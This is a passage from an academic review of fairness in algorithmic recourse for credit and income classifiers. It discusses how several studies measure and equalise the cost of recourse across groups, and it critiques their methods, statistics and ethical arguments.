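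It is also unclear how much of the improvement is specific to MISOB. About 24% of the people in the Adult data earn more than $50,000, but the ordinary network predicted a high income for only around 10%. Lowering its cut-off for everyone would also have reduced the burden of every group, perhaps with little loss of accuracy, but the experiments don't include this comparison. With MISOB, accuracy rose slightly while true positive rates roughly doubled, which suggests that the ordinary network, after six passes through the data, predicted high incomes too rarely.

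For racial groups with Growing Spheres, the worst-off group's expected cost was 115.69 and its social burden 4.56. If both were measured on the same scale, the rejection rates would imply that the average rejected person was roughly 20 times as far from acceptance as the average wrongly rejected person. Wrongly rejected people probably are closer, but a difference that large may mean that the program put the two measures on different scales, so comparing training methods within a column is safer than comparing figures across columns.

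### Post-processing for equal true positive rates

Post-processing raised the worst-off group's burden in eight of the nine cases and left it unchanged in the other. In the experiments that grouped people by sex, it more than doubled the burden for C-CHVAE and multiplied it by five for Growing Spheres. Barrainkua and colleagues conclude that making predictions fairer does not guarantee fairer recourse and can make it worse.

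When the groups were women and men, post-processing gave both a true positive rate of 0.00. It equalised the rates by rejecting almost every qualified person, which is an extreme example of levelling down. Barrainkua and colleagues saw a milder example on other data, where the method equalised the rates by lowering the better-off group's rate.

But this is weak evidence about equal opportunity in general. A lender that wanted equal true positive rates could achieve them in other ways, and would not choose a classifier that turned down nearly everyone. The results were also very unstable. For racial groups, the worst-off group's true positive rate averaged 0.37, with a standard deviation of 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1. The reported accuracy of 80% is also puzzling, because predicting a low income for everyone in the Adult data is right only about 76% of the time.

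Cost of recourse is also hard to define for this method. If a random flip turns an acceptance into a rejection, the person is already on the accepting side of the boundary, and no change to their features would guarantee a different result. The distance to the nearest accepted profile therefore doesn't measure what the person has to do.

### Two credit data sets

Barrainkua and colleagues repeated the comparison on the German credit data and Give Me Some Credit, grouping people by whether they were over 30. MISOB again had the lowest worst-group burden for all three recourse methods, with both a neural network and a linear model. These results add little to the Adult experiments because the classifiers were so poor.

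On the German data, every version of the classifier had an accuracy between 61% and 67%. Accepting everyone would have been more accurate, at 70%, and would have reduced the burden to zero. MISOB moved the classifiers towards accepting everyone. With the linear model and the Wachter method, the lower of the two groups' acceptance rates rose from 75% to 91%, and the worst-group burden fell from 1.14 to 0.11. Results also varied widely between runs. For the neural network with Growing Spheres, the burden fell from 30.92 to 13.78, but the standard deviations were 61.27 and 39.10.

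Barrainkua and colleagues removed good borrowers from the Give Me Some Credit dataset until half of the sample had experienced financial distress. Accuracy was between 51% and 59%, while random guessing would score 50%. They acknowledge that low data quality may have kept them from training strong classifiers. MISOB still cut the worst-group burden by 26% to 76%, but this is much easier with a classifier that barely outperforms chance than with a good one, because there is little accuracy to lose.

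Across the Adult experiments, increasing $\alpha$ kept improving the results for the worst-off group, but values above 0.5 could reduce accuracy. A developer therefore has to choose how much accuracy to give up, as with $\lambda$ in FairSVM.

### Unequal costs for the same change

Barrainkua and colleagues' definitions allow the cost of a change to depend on who makes it, which would cover Milli and colleagues' case of a group whose costs are 1.5 times as high. In their experiments, though, Barrainkua and colleagues measure cost by the same straight-line distance for everyone. They list more realistic cost models as future work, along with advice that expires and models that change.

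The choice of cost matters for a worst-group measure because it determines which group counts as the worst off. With the Wachter method and groups by race, MISOB left burdens of 0.79 for the worst-off group and 0.63 for the best-off. If the same change were 30% harder for members of the best-off group, their true burden would be 0.82 and they would be the worst off. MISOB would also give too little weight in training to people whose changes are harder than their distances suggest.

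## Whether distance measures effort, and whether effort should be equal

Every criterion so far treats group differences in the cost of recourse, or in the chance of obtaining it, as something to correct. Gupta and colleagues defend this assumption in a single paragraph, arguing that recourse protects people's agency and so may be difficult but should not be impossible.

That argument supports giving everyone recourse, but a lender could do that while asking a week's work of one group and a year's work of another. Their argument for equality comes from their business-loan example, where one group has recourse in name only. They say that anyone who values recourse should not want a system to treat some people that way.

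They also reject the complaint that equalising recourse "lowers the bar for the disadvantaged", because people who make it assume the bar was in the right place, when its position may itself be evidence of structural disadvantage. This is a fair answer to someone who treats the existing cut-off as neutral, but it does not show that any particular cut-off is wrong. In the earlier example where equalising average shortfalls lowered one group's cut-off by $92,500, the original cut-off had produced no errors. The constraint responds to distances in the same way whether or not the original cut-off was right. Gupta and colleagues say they want to address unequal recourse "when appropriate", but give no test for when that is.

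### Recourse as security

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, one of the four people behind the 2019 proposal, developed the ethical case further with the philosopher Mark Alfano in *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse* (2020). They start from the way people plan. Someone takes out a loan to buy a car, so that they can reach a better job and support a family, and being refused the loan upsets the rest of the plan. They cite a study of suspended driving licences in New Jersey, in which 42% of the people affected reported losing their jobs, and 45% of those could not find another.

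People in this position need to know that they could reverse the next decision as well as this one. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano describe this with a term from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who calls a good *modally robust* if it delivers a benefit across a range of possible circumstances. Friendship is one example, since a friend favours you now and would still favour you if your luck turned. Similarly, someone who has recourse can get today's refusal reversed and could get others reversed if they came. This lets people make long-term plans and trust the institutions those plans depend on. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano add that followers of Kant can reach the same conclusion from human dignity, which rests on the capacity to choose goals and direct one's own life.

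The argument is about each person's security, and it does not imply that costs must be equal. Two people who both have reliable recourse at a manageable cost both have the good, even if the cost is higher for one of them. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano say their concern is with the least well off.

They are also wary of offering recourse regardless of its cost. A would-be pilot with poor eyesight might qualify only after risky surgery, and recommending the surgery implies that anyone who declines it is to blame for the rejection. They suggest an upper limit on cost, above which the institution would still describe the lowest-cost route but warn that it is probably too onerous. The share of people over the limit would then point to problems that individuals cannot solve. Equal improvability compares something close to this share across groups, and both approaches face the problem of where to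 set the limit.

### One cost function for everybody

The 2019 measure gives each feature a single cost for everyone. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano call the equivalent assumption about students manifestly untrue. In their example, a university admits anyone for whom

$$0.5 \times \frac{\text{SAT}}{1500} + 0.5 \times \frac{\text{GPA}}{3} \ge 1,$$

where SAT is an entrance test score and GPA is the average school grade. A student with 1200 and 3.0 can qualify by raising the test score by 300 points or the grade average by 0.6. They assume that 0.1 on the grade average is as hard to gain as 10 points on the test, put the cost of the grades route at 600 points, and conclude that she should retake the test. But at that rate, a rise of 0.6 is worth only 60 test points, so she should work on her grades.

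Which route on the slip is easier depends on the exchange rate between grades and test points. Retaking the test is easier only if raising the grade average by 0.1 is harder than gaining 50 points on the test. That may be true for some students and not others, and the university can't tell which from their records. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano argue that using an average rate for everyone favours the majority at the expense of minorities and outliers. This matters more for comparing groups than for advising individuals, because an average rate is more likely to get the smaller group's costs wrong.

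Some changes are open only to certain people. Ustun and colleagues assume that everyone can open a savings account, but an undocumented immigrant may be unable to. Other changes are possible one at a time but not together. Someone could take a master's degree or work overtime to pay off debt, but probably not both at once. Minimising straight-line distance nevertheless often produces a recommendation to change everything a little.

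### Plausible for one group and not another

Yetukuri and colleagues propose judging what people can do from what others with similar latent characteristics have done. Latent characteristics are those the model leaves out, such as age, sex or marital status. In their example, one group's working hours have a single broad peak, while the other group's have two separate peaks with few people in between.

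Suppose a lender requires 30 hours of paid work a week, and one applicant from each group works 22, which is 8 hours short. In the first group, people work every number of hours from 15 to 50, so a 30-hour job is easy to find. In the second, nearly everyone works about 20 hours or about 40, because the jobs open to them offer only those hours. The second applicant would have to go to 40 hours, an increase of 18, but the 2019 measure records the same cost for both.

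Group-level plausibility measures how believable a new profile is for a member of a particular group. It is higher if many people have similar profiles and if the profile resembles those of approved people from the applicant's own group. A rejected person should therefore ask how they could join the approved people who share their background.

The method first identifies the latent groups from a sample by clustering people with similar characteristics. It then solves a constrained training problem, which looks for a model that equalises the cost of recourse across those groups. This resembles Problem 1, but the groups can come from the data and the feasibility of a change depends on the group. In tests on simulated and real data, Yetukuri and colleagues found that the method can produce models with better overall costs and more feasible recourse at the group level.

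Plausibility in this sense is measured from past data. Few people in the second group work 30 hours, perhaps because no such jobs exist for them, because they prefer not to, or because employers have kept them out. The density of the data is the same in all three cases. If lenders have rarely approved women who run building firms, that route will look implausible for the next woman who asks, and the advice will steer her towards the profiles of women already approved. Gao and Lakkaraju warned about this kind of segregation, and their balanced recourse works against it by drawing on both groups. An applicant may still do better today with advice based on her own group, even if such advice keeps the groups apart over time.

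Clusters also may not match the groups that the law protects. A cluster of part-time workers will contain both women and men, and even if average recourse costs are equal across clusters, women could face higher costs than men within every cluster.

### Effort already made

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Effort-aware Fairness*, object to calling any of these quantities effort. Two people can have identical CVs even though one worked much harder for theirs, and no distance from the present profile to the decision boundary can show that difference. They argue that effort should depend only on a person's history, whereas the distance changes whenever the lender changes its model. They also point out that recourse is defined only for rejected people. It therefore can't be used in *individual fairness*, the principle that similar people should get similar outcomes, because that requires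 comparing rejected people with accepted ones.

The objection holds for the word "effort", but it is weaker against the criterion of equal recourse costs. The cost of recourse is what a particular lender requires of an applicant, so it has to depend on the lender. If one lender requires an income of $40,000 and another $50,000, an applicant who earns $35,000 has the same past whichever lender they apply to, but needs a raise three times as large to qualify at the second.

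To measure past effort, Nguyen and colleagues use a philosophical account that treats effort as force exerted against a resistance. Following Newton's second law, they multiply *inertia*, meaning disadvantages outside a person's control, by *acceleration*, meaning how a relevant feature has changed over time. For a household with yearly incomes $x_1, \dots, x_4$ in units of $10,000, the score is

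$$E = m \cdot \sigma(\bar A), \qquad \bar A = \tfrac{1}{2}(x_4 - x_2),$$

where $m$ is inertia and $\sigma$ is a curve that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. They write $\bar A$ as an average of two accelerations in cumulative income, but the terms cancel to the expression above. The first year drops out entirely. A household whose income went from $20,000 to $60,000 in the second year and stayed there gets the same score as one that earned $60,000 throughout.

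The inertia term causes more trouble. Nguyen and colleagues wanted to use childhood poverty, but their data did not include it, so they used race, which they call an imperfect proxy. They divided each racial group's child poverty rate by the highest rate, 39%, which gives Black households an inertia of 1 and white households 0.33. No white household can score above 0.33, however fast its income grows, while a Black household with a constant income scores 0.5.

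Their group criterion requires a model to give similar predictions to people in different groups who have made the same effort. With these values, an effort score between 0.2 and 0.3 describes white households whose incomes rose by between about $8,000 and $44,000 from the second year to the fourth, and Black households whose incomes fell by between about $17,000 and $28,000. Treating these households as having made equal effort makes little sense.

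The proxy also affects comparisons that aren't about race. Nguyen and colleagues tested models that predict unpaid credit card balances for 704 American households. They warn that one model, a random forest, treats women and men alike overall but is among the least equal for households with effort scores between 0.4 and 0.6. No white or Asian household can score in that range, so the warning applies only to other households.

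Their experiment on how people judge fairness is more informative. They recruited 149 American residents with bachelor's degrees and showed them charts of either yearly household incomes or yearly arrests. Each set had one reference case and four others, which matched it in trend, total, both or neither. Participants rated how different each pair was in trend, total and overall, then gave each case the risk score they considered fair.

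| What participants judged | Correlation with difference in trend | Correlation with difference in total |
|---|---|---|
| Incomes: overall difference | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| Incomes: gap between fair risk scores | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Arrests: overall difference | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Arrests: gap between fair risk scores | 0.42 | 0.21 |

*Results from Nguyen and colleagues. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two judgements always rise together.*

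People in both settings clearly paid attention to the direction in which someone was moving. But the experiment never mentioned effort or childhood disadvantage. A participant may have given a lower risk score to a household with rising income because it seemed more likely to pay, not to reward hard work. One participant wrote that the end of the chart matters as well as the trend, because that is when a bank would decide.

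A person's history can still improve the measurement of recourse. Suppose two applicants are each $10,000 short of the required income, and one has had a $5,000 raise in each of the past three years while the other's pay has not changed. The first will probably qualify in two years without doing anything differently. Neither the 2019 distance nor any of the causal costs would differ between these two people.

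### Unequal starting points and limited places

Bell, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness in Algorithmic Recourse Through the Lens of Substantive Equality of Opportunity*, accept that people may have to improve to get what they want, but ask where each person started. A version published in 2025, *How Much Effort Is Enough*, calls their criterion "effort-aware fairness", a label that Nguyen and colleagues use for a different idea.

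Formal equality of opportunity requires a contest to judge everyone by the same relevant qualifications. Substantive equality of opportunity also requires that people had a fair chance to acquire those qualifications. *Towards Substantive Conceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* (Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich, 2022) uses this distinction to explain why well-known fairness criteria conflict. Some criteria concern how people reached their current position and others concern how they will perform, and the two kinds can't both be satisfied when people have not had fair life chances.

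Bell and colleagues adopt the luck-egalitarian version, which aims to remove the effects of luck and keep those of effort. They take from the economist John Roemer the idea of a *type*, a set of people who share the same morally arbitrary circumstances. Because these circumstances affect both people's qualifications and how much effort they make, Roemer holds that people should be compared only with others of their own type. Heidari and colleagues follow the same reasoning when they rank people within their own sex.

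In their example, two students, Anne and Dawn, apply to a school's gifted programme. Anne scores just below the cut-off and Dawn far below it, probably because of their families' circumstances. Both work hard and improve a lot. Anne gets in on her second attempt, but Dawn still has not got in after re-applying three times.

Bell and colleagues simulated this kind of contest over 20 rounds. The simulation began with 1,000 applicants from two groups. Each round had 100 places and added 100 new applicants. The strongest applicants in both groups were equally good, but the weaker ones in the disadvantaged group started up to three standard deviations behind their counterparts. After each round, rejected applicants improved by a random amount and tried again. The simulation recorded how many rounds people took to be accepted and how far they had moved by then, which Bell and colleagues call effort-to-recourse.

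Their remedy, *circumstance-normalized selection*, is in effect a quota that gives each group places in proportion to its size and fills them with the group's highest scorers. They compared it with Andrea Ferrario and Michele Loi's method, which retrains the model on data that includes the profiles recommended to rejected people.

| Disadvantaged group's improvement per round | Outcome | No remedy | Quotas | Retraining | Both |
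|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the other group's | Effort ratio | 1.64 | 1.21 | 1.24 | 1.06 |
| | Extra rounds | 1.57 | 0.04 | 2.48 | 0.02 |
| Half the other group's | Effort ratio | 1.43 | 0.98 | 1.17 | 0.95 |
| | Extra rounds | 2.53 | −0.03 | 3.30 | −0.05 |
| Twice the other group's | Effort ratio | 1.61 | 1.67 | 1.19 | 1.18 |
| | Extra rounds | −0.17 | −0.05 | 0.93 | 0.03 |

*Results from Bell and colleagues for the largest difference in starting points. The effort ratio divides the disadvantaged group's average effort per success by the other group's, and the extra rounds are how much longer its members took.*

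Without a remedy, members of the disadvantaged group who improved as fast as their rivals needed 64% more effort and about one and a half more rounds. When they improved twice as fast, they only just caught up on time. Bell and colleagues conclude that effort alone may not make up for a bad start, because new rivals keep arriving while people are catching up.

Quotas removed the difference in waiting time in every case, as expected, because members of each group then compete only with each other for a fixed share of the places. They did not always even out effort. When the disadvantaged group improved twice as fast, quotas raised the effort ratio at all four starting gaps that Bell and colleagues tested, although their text calls the result an improvement. With no difference in starting points, the ratio rose from 1.06 to 1.37. Retraining reduced the difference in effort but often lengthened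 the wait. Bell and colleagues suspect that this is because more people cross the easier boundary, which increases competition.

They also tried the 2019 training method but left it out of the main comparison, because in one experiment the boundary gradually reversed until applicants had to lower both features to be accepted. Closing the recourse gap can require a classifier to count a useful feature against applicants, as noted earlier for FairSVM. Retraining after each round on people who have already responded to the last boundary probably lets such distortions accumulate. Two of the twelve average effort ratios under this method were negative, which suggests that some applicants were accepted by getting worse. Each average comes from only ten runs, and the results vary widely, but they are a reason not to apply the method repeatedly to a population that reacts.

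Bell and colleagues' measure corrects for where people start but not for how hard it is to move, because it still treats effort as distance moved. Dawn gets the same credit as Anne for each extra point, even if each point takes her more time because she has no tutor or has a job after school. In the simulation, a group that improves half as fast counts as making half the effort, even though its members might be working just as hard.

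### Equal distance, adjusted effort or enough recourse

The case for equalising plain distance, as Gupta and colleagues do, is that a lender is responsible for its own decision boundary but not for all of an applicant's circumstances. The same change in features counts as the same distance for everyone, and an auditor who has the model can check the result. No one has to decide which changes are harder for which group. This is an advantage because a lender that assumes, for example, that raises are harder for women to get has to use sex to compute the cost of recourse, and applies an average to women for whom it is false.

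The reply is that using the same exchange rate for every group is also an assumption. If one group's jobs come only in 20 or 40 hours a week, the measure will always understate that group's effort, and a lender that demands more effort from the group could still pass the audit.

Adjusting for circumstances, by ranking people within their group or using quotas, rests on the idea that people should bear the consequences of their choices but not of their luck. Such adjustment suits the gifted programme well, because the programme is meant to develop ability, and Dawn's improvement from a low base is evidence of ability that her score doesn't reflect.

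The objection is that a group's average circumstances are not those of every member. If the quota cut-offs are 70 for the advantaged group and 60 for the other, a student from a rich family in the disadvantaged group gets in with 65, while a student from a poor family in the advantaged group is rejected with 68. Finer types would help, but institutions seldom have the data, which is why Nguyen and colleagues used race instead. Von Kügelgen and colleagues' causal twins avoid group averages but require a model of how group membership shaped each person's life.

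The adjustment is also poorly suited to some decisions. A loan helps borrowers only if they can repay it, whatever the reasons for their low income. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that rewarding effort sometimes means choosing people with lower scores, but leave the downsides to future work. They also suggest judging returning applicants only on how much they have improved, for instance when someone appeals against a social media ban. Where places are scarce, that rule would reward anyone who deliberately submitted a weak first application.

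Others do not claim that effort should be equal. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano hold that what matters is that everyone has a workable way to reverse a bad decision. *From Explanation to Recommendation* bases the ethics of recourse on the capability approach, a theory that judges social arrangements by what people are able to do and be. This kind of standard avoids levelling down, because making one group's recourse harder never gives anyone else a workable route. It also draws attention to people with no recourse at all, who do not show up in the average distance.

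But a minimum standard doesn't address the example that Gupta and colleagues started with. Suppose a lender asks one group for a weekend course and the other for two years of evening work, and both fall below the limit on acceptable cost. Everybody has recourse, but the lender may still be discriminating. Equal cost is also not enough by itself. Boxer and Neill (2025), in *Realizing the Promises of Algorithmic Recourse through Reliability, Accessibility, and Fairness Principles*, require reliability and accessibility as well as fairness. Advice of equal cost does little for people who never receive it, or whom the lender rejects again after they follow it.

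A more sceptical view is that recourse is the wrong thing to offer. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Explanation Hacking*, argue that choosing explanations because they are feasible and actionable has ethical downsides, and that explanations should aim at understanding instead. For example, a lender could tell an applicant to close two credit cards and never mention that her neighbourhood lowered her score the most. The advice would work, but she would not know that she might have grounds for complaint. Equalising the cost of following such advice across groups would not help her.

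Venkatasubramanian and Alfano consider the objection that recourse distracts from the insecurity that makes people need it, and puts the work on those with the least time and money. They answer that institutions can address both insecurity and recourse, and that recourse already exists but is badly distributed. The wealthy hire lawyers to cancel parking tickets, and the well-connected call in favours to get jobs. This answer goes further than their main argument, because they are objecting that some people have much better recourse than others, and guaranteeing everyone enough recourse would not correct that.

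Much of this dispute depends on how hard particular changes are for particular people, and researchers have almost no direct evidence about that. Bell and colleagues know of no public data set that records people receiving recourse advice and acting on it. They write that even the standard example, a bank telling a rejected applicant what to change, seems not to exist outside the research literature. The nearest real equivalent may be the standard reasons that American lenders give for a refusal, but lenders need not state what change would be enough.

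## Changing the predictions, the advice or the circumstances instead

The 2019 proposal moves the decision boundary until the recourse gap is small. A lender could instead apply an ordinary fairness method to its predictions and hope that equal recourse follows. It could also keep its classifier and equalise the advice it gives. A government could leave the classifier and the advice unchanged and change applicants' circumstances, for example with subsidies. These options place the burden on different people.

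### Counterfactual fairness does not close the gap

Counterfactual fairness requires each person to get the same decision as their twin. In the credit-card example, the lender meets this standard and still leaves a recourse gap. Von Kügelgen and colleagues write this counterexample as a causal model:

$$A := U_A, \qquad X := (2-A)\,U_X, \qquad h(X) = \operatorname{sign}(X).$$

Here $A$ is 1 for the first group and 0 for the second, $U_X$ follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and $X$ is income minus the shared average. Income is the only feature, so changing it affects no other feature, and the gap is the same whether we measure distance or causal cost.

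The proof works because a yes-or-no decision discards how far each person fell short. Von Kügelgen and colleagues note that a classifier that outputs a probability would generally fail the test here. With a logistic curve, for example, someone with an income of −1 would have a 27% chance of approval and their twin at −2 a 12% chance. For a linear classifier, twins with equal scores are equally far from the boundary, so a lender that applied counterfactual fairness to its scores would also equalise the twins' distances from the boundary. To do so, it would have to drop features that depend on group membership or correct for that dependence.

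Von Kügelgen and colleagues describe fair prediction and fair recourse as complementary, with neither implying the other. That is right for group averages, but the individual criterion is stricter. If accepted people have a cost of zero and rejected people a positive cost, twins with equal costs must receive the same decision, so equal recourse for every pair of twins guarantees counterfactually fair decisions. Counterfactually fair decisions do not guarantee equal recourse.

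### Testing ordinary bias corrections

Lenders are more likely to use simpler corrections, which need no causal model. Mustafa Cavus and Yigitcan Yardimci tested three of them on five data sets in *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?*, published in November 2026.

| Data set | People | Features | Group treated as privileged | Group treated as unprivileged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 800 | 20 | Single men | Women and men who are not single |
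| Taiwan credit | 7,000 | 23 | Men | Women |
| FICO home equity loans | 7,000 | 23 | Credit history of 15 years or more | Shorter credit history |
| Give Me Some Credit | 25,000 | 10 | Aged 35 or over | Under 35 |
| Adult income | 32,561 | 12 | Men | Women |

*Data sets and groups in the study by Cavus and Yardimci.*

On three-quarters of each data set, they trained a logistic regression, a random forest and a gradient boosting model, which adds small decision trees one at a time to correct earlier errors. They then retrained each model after altering its training data in one of three ways:

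- Reweighting gives more weight to combinations of group and outcome that are rare in the data.
- Uniform resampling repeats records from under-represented groups.
- Preferential resampling repeats or removes records close to the decision boundary, where the model is least certain.

They used three programs to generate advice for rejected people in the remaining quarter. What-If picks the most similar person in the training data whom the model accepts. NICE also starts from a real person but changes as few features as possible. MOC runs an evolutionary search, which repeatedly mixes and selects candidate profiles. From its results, Cavus and Yardimci kept the candidate closest to the applicant. The programs could not change the protected attribute, and all the changes they suggested reversed the model's decision.

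The study measures proximity, the distance between a person's profile and the recommended one; sparsity, the number of features that change; and minimality, how far the recommended profile's predicted probability lies beyond the cut-off. For each measure, the gap is the unprivileged group's average minus the privileged group's, or zero if that difference is negative.

Without correction, the average proximity gap was 0.0076. Reweighting raised it to 0.0121 and uniform resampling to 0.0125. The minimality gap rose from 0.200 to 0.234 with reweighting and 0.270 with uniform resampling. Preferential resampling lowered the minimality gap to 0.0925, and its sparsity gap was 0.144. Cavus and Yardimci conclude that fair predictions do not guarantee fair recourse, and they recommend preferential resampling to improve both. They suggest that it strengthens the data near the decision boundary, while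 reweighting pushes the boundary into regions with few unprivileged applicants. They did not measure where the boundary moved.

### How much the study shows

The changes in proximity are small. The study uses Gower's distance, which divides each feature's change by that feature's range and averages over all features, so it runs from 0 to 1. Reweighting increased the gap by 0.0045. With 20 features, that is the same as moving one feature by 9% of its range.

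Chance could also account for a gap of this size. Cavus and Yardimci sampled up to 50 rejected people from each group, and the German test set contained only 14 from the unprivileged group and 22 from the privileged one. Because the measure replaces negative differences with zero, only sampling errors in one direction affect it. If individual distances had a standard deviation of 0.1, two groups of 50 with identical true averages would show an average gap of 0.008, about the same as the uncorrected models showed. The measure also can't detect a correction that overcorrects. If the average distance became 0.05 for women and 0.20 for men, the study would record a gap of zero, while the 2019 measure would record 0.15.

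Preferential resampling is credited with improvements on the measures where the evidence is weakest. Cavus and Yardimci used Friedman tests, which rank the alternatives within each block of results and check whether the rankings agree across blocks. The four versions of the training data differed significantly on proximity (p = 0.0016), but not on sparsity (p = 0.706) or minimality (p = 0.580). Cavus and Yardimci describe the last two results as "consistent performance", but a non-significant result means only that the test did not detect a difference between the methods. The same applies to their conclusion that the type of model does not drive recourse disparities, which they drew from tests that included a p-value of 0.058 for proximity.

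Even the significant results may be overstated. With one block per data set, a Friedman statistic cannot exceed 10 for three alternatives or 15 for four, yet the study reports 11.09 and 15.29. The tests must therefore have counted several results from the same data set as separate blocks. Those results come from many of the same people, so they are not independent.

The corrections also did not reliably make the predictions fair. In the study, a model counts as fair if the unprivileged group's rate divided by the privileged group's is between 0.80 and 1.25. The following counts cover the study's 15 combinations of model and data set.

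| Training data | Acceptance rates within the fair range | True positive rates within the fair range | Ratio of true positive rates on Adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 6 of 15 | 12 of 15 | 0.91 to 0.93 |
| Reweighting | 8 of 15 | 12 of 15 | 1.25 to 1.31 |
| Uniform resampling | 8 of 15 | 14 of 15 | 1.09 to 1.29 |
| Preferential resampling | 14 of 15 | 11 of 15 | 1.61 to 1.77 |

*Counts from the ratios that Cavus and Yardimci report.*

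Reweighting brought acceptance rates into the fair range in only two more cases, so a wider recourse gap after reweighting is not quite an example of fair predictions with unfair recourse. Preferential resampling equalised acceptance rates in almost every case, but on the Adult data it made the predictions unfair in a different way. Women with high incomes became 1.6 to 1.8 times as likely to be accepted as men with high incomes, violating a fairness criterion that the uncorrected models had met.

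On the FICO data, the uncorrected models accepted people with short credit histories about 1.7 times as often as people with long ones, the reverse of what lenders usually find. If the study coded the outcome backwards, its one-sided measure would reflect the wrong group's burden there.

The general conclusion still holds, because the counterexample proves it without any data, and Barrainkua and colleagues' experiments with post-processing support it. The study is much weaker evidence about which correction a lender should choose. Any of them leaves the lender worse off, because it loses accuracy and approves people it would otherwise have rejected. Some applicants are worse off too, if the correction leads the lender to reject them or to lend them money they can't repay.

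### Equalising the advice

A lender could keep its classifier and choose advice that costs both groups the same. Gupta and colleagues considered this in 2019, in the form of an integer programme that picks each person's flipset to minimise

$$\Big|\sum_{i \in G_1^-} c_i v_i - \sum_{j \in G_{-1}^-} c_j v_j\Big|,$$

where $c_i v_i$ is the cost of the changes recommended to person $i$. They rejected it because people could still take a cheaper route across the same boundary.

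Another problem with the formula is that it compares totals instead of averages. If the lender rejects 60 women and 30 men, each 2 units from acceptance, the totals are 120 and 60. Equalising them would mean telling each man to make changes of 4 units, although the recourse gap was already zero.

Gupta and colleagues' objection assumes that people can find the easier route. If the lender keeps its model secret, a man who needs a raise of $5,000 but is told to get $10,000 may well spend another year working towards the larger raise. The women are no better off whether he follows the advice or ignores it.

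Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Explain it in the Same Way!*, nevertheless equalise the advice, because a lender can do this without retraining its model. Their program first calculates the ordinary cost of advice for a sample from each group and keeps the list of costs from the group with the higher average. For each new person with profile $x$, it draws a cost $z$ at random from that list and looks for the profile $x'$ that minimises

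$$\theta(x,x') + C_0\,\ell(h(x'),+1) + C_1 \max\big(0,\ z-\theta(x,x')\big).$$

Here $\theta$ is the cost of the advice, $\ell$ is a penalty for failing to reverse the decision, and $C_0$ and $C_1$ are weights. Artelt and Hammer describe the last term as a penalty on advice that costs more than $z$, but the formula penalises advice that costs less. If $C_1$ is above 1 and the search works perfectly, a person whose lowest-cost route costs less than $z$ gets advice that costs exactly $z$. Everyone else gets their lowest-cost route.

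This raises the average cost of advice for both groups. Suppose the two members of group A have costs of 1 and 3, and the two members of group B both have a cost of 1. The averages are 2 and 1, so the program draws $z$ from A's costs. Anyone with a cost of 1 is then equally likely to get advice costing 1 or 3. Group A's average rises to 2.5 and group B's to 2, which halves the gap. But nobody gets easier advice than before, and two people with identical profiles can receive different advice.

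Artelt and Hammer tested the method with three classifiers on data about credit card customers, law school applicants, and American communities with high or low crime rates. Only the crime data had sizeable gaps between groups in every case, so the clearest evidence concerns communities rather than individual applicants.

| Classifier | Ordinary advice: worse-off group | Ordinary advice: other group | Equalised advice: worse-off group | Equalised advice: other group |
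|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 1.75 | 1.20 | 2.06 | 1.91 |
| Decision tree | 1.52 | 1.06 | 1.61 | 1.52 |
| Naive Bayes | 7.06 | 5.47 | 7.21 | 8.16 |

*Median cost of the closest successful profile on the crime data, from Artelt and Hammer.*

The gap shrank in all three cases, and under naive Bayes, a simple probability model, it also reversed. The median cost rose for both groups with every data set and classifier. For logistic regression on the credit card data, where the gap had been only 0.01, the costs rose by about 70% and the gap grew to 0.03.

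In a second version, the program could recommend only profiles from the training data. Costs then fell for some groups, for example from 74.42 to 58.88 for the worse-off group under naive Bayes on the crime data. The method gives weight to reversing the decision but does not require it, so some of the lower-cost advice may not have reversed the decision.

The experiments also included every correctly classified person, whether the model accepted or rejected them. For the accepted people, the cost is the distance to a rejection, which is no burden. Because the experiments covered only correct decisions, they leave out qualified people whom the model rejected by mistake, the group that social burden is meant to protect.

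In *Fair Recourse for All*, Ezzeddine, Ammar and colleagues (2026) address identical people receiving different advice. They train a program by trial and error to recommend changes, rewarding it for giving similar people similar advice and for treating groups equally, as measured by two criteria from Kavouras and colleagues, equal effectiveness and equal choice for recourse. They report that on three data sets the program met both the individual and group requirements while keeping the advice realistic and close to people's current profiles. They intend it for models whose predictions are already fair. Like CounterFair, it doesn't change the decision boundary, so it can't reduce anyone's minimum cost of recourse.

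### Better advice for the worse-off group

A lender can lower the cost of recourse without moving the boundary if it currently advises larger changes than necessary. Suppose a rejected woman and a rejected man both fall 1 unit short of the boundary. If the nearest accepted person in the lender's records is 3 units away from her and 1.2 away from him, a program that copies real people will tell her to change two and a half times as much. This gap comes entirely from how the program searches for advice, since both applicants are equally far from the boundary.

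Cavus and Yardimci's study suggests that this happens in practice. Relative to privileged groups, unprivileged groups got significantly more demanding advice from What-If, which copies the nearest accepted person, than from the alternatives. MOC, which can recommend profiles that nobody in the data has, kept the proximity and sparsity gaps near zero on all five data sets. The programs differed significantly on proximity (p = 0.014) and minimality (p = 0.004), but not on sparsity (p = 0.074). These tests share the weaknesses described above. A better search also tends to shorten everyone's distances, which shrinks the absolute gap even if the ratio between the groups stays the same.

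Replacing a poor search with a good one takes the lender some computing time and makes nobody's advice worse, so it's an obvious first step. People in a particular group may still be unable to reach the nearest profile, as with the applicant whose group has only 20-hour and 40-hour jobs. What-If at least recommends profiles that exist.

### Why no shared cut-off closes the credit-card gap

When the search is already exact, as it is with a single feature, only the boundary or the people can change. In the credit-card example, a group whose incomes have standard deviation $\sigma$ has an average shortfall of

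$$t + \sigma\,\frac{\varphi(t/\sigma)}{\Phi(t/\sigma)}$$

among its rejected members when the cut-off is $t$. Here $\varphi$ is the height of the standard bell curve and $\Phi$ is the area under it to the left of a point. The formula gives these results for the two groups, whose standard deviations are 1 and 2.

| Cut-off | Average shortfall, first group | Average shortfall, second group | Recourse gap | Accepted, first group | Accepted, second group |
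|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.28 | 0.88 | 0.59 | 99.9% | 93.3% |
| 0 | 0.80 | 1.60 | 0.80 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 1.29 | 2.02 | 0.73 | 16% | 31% |
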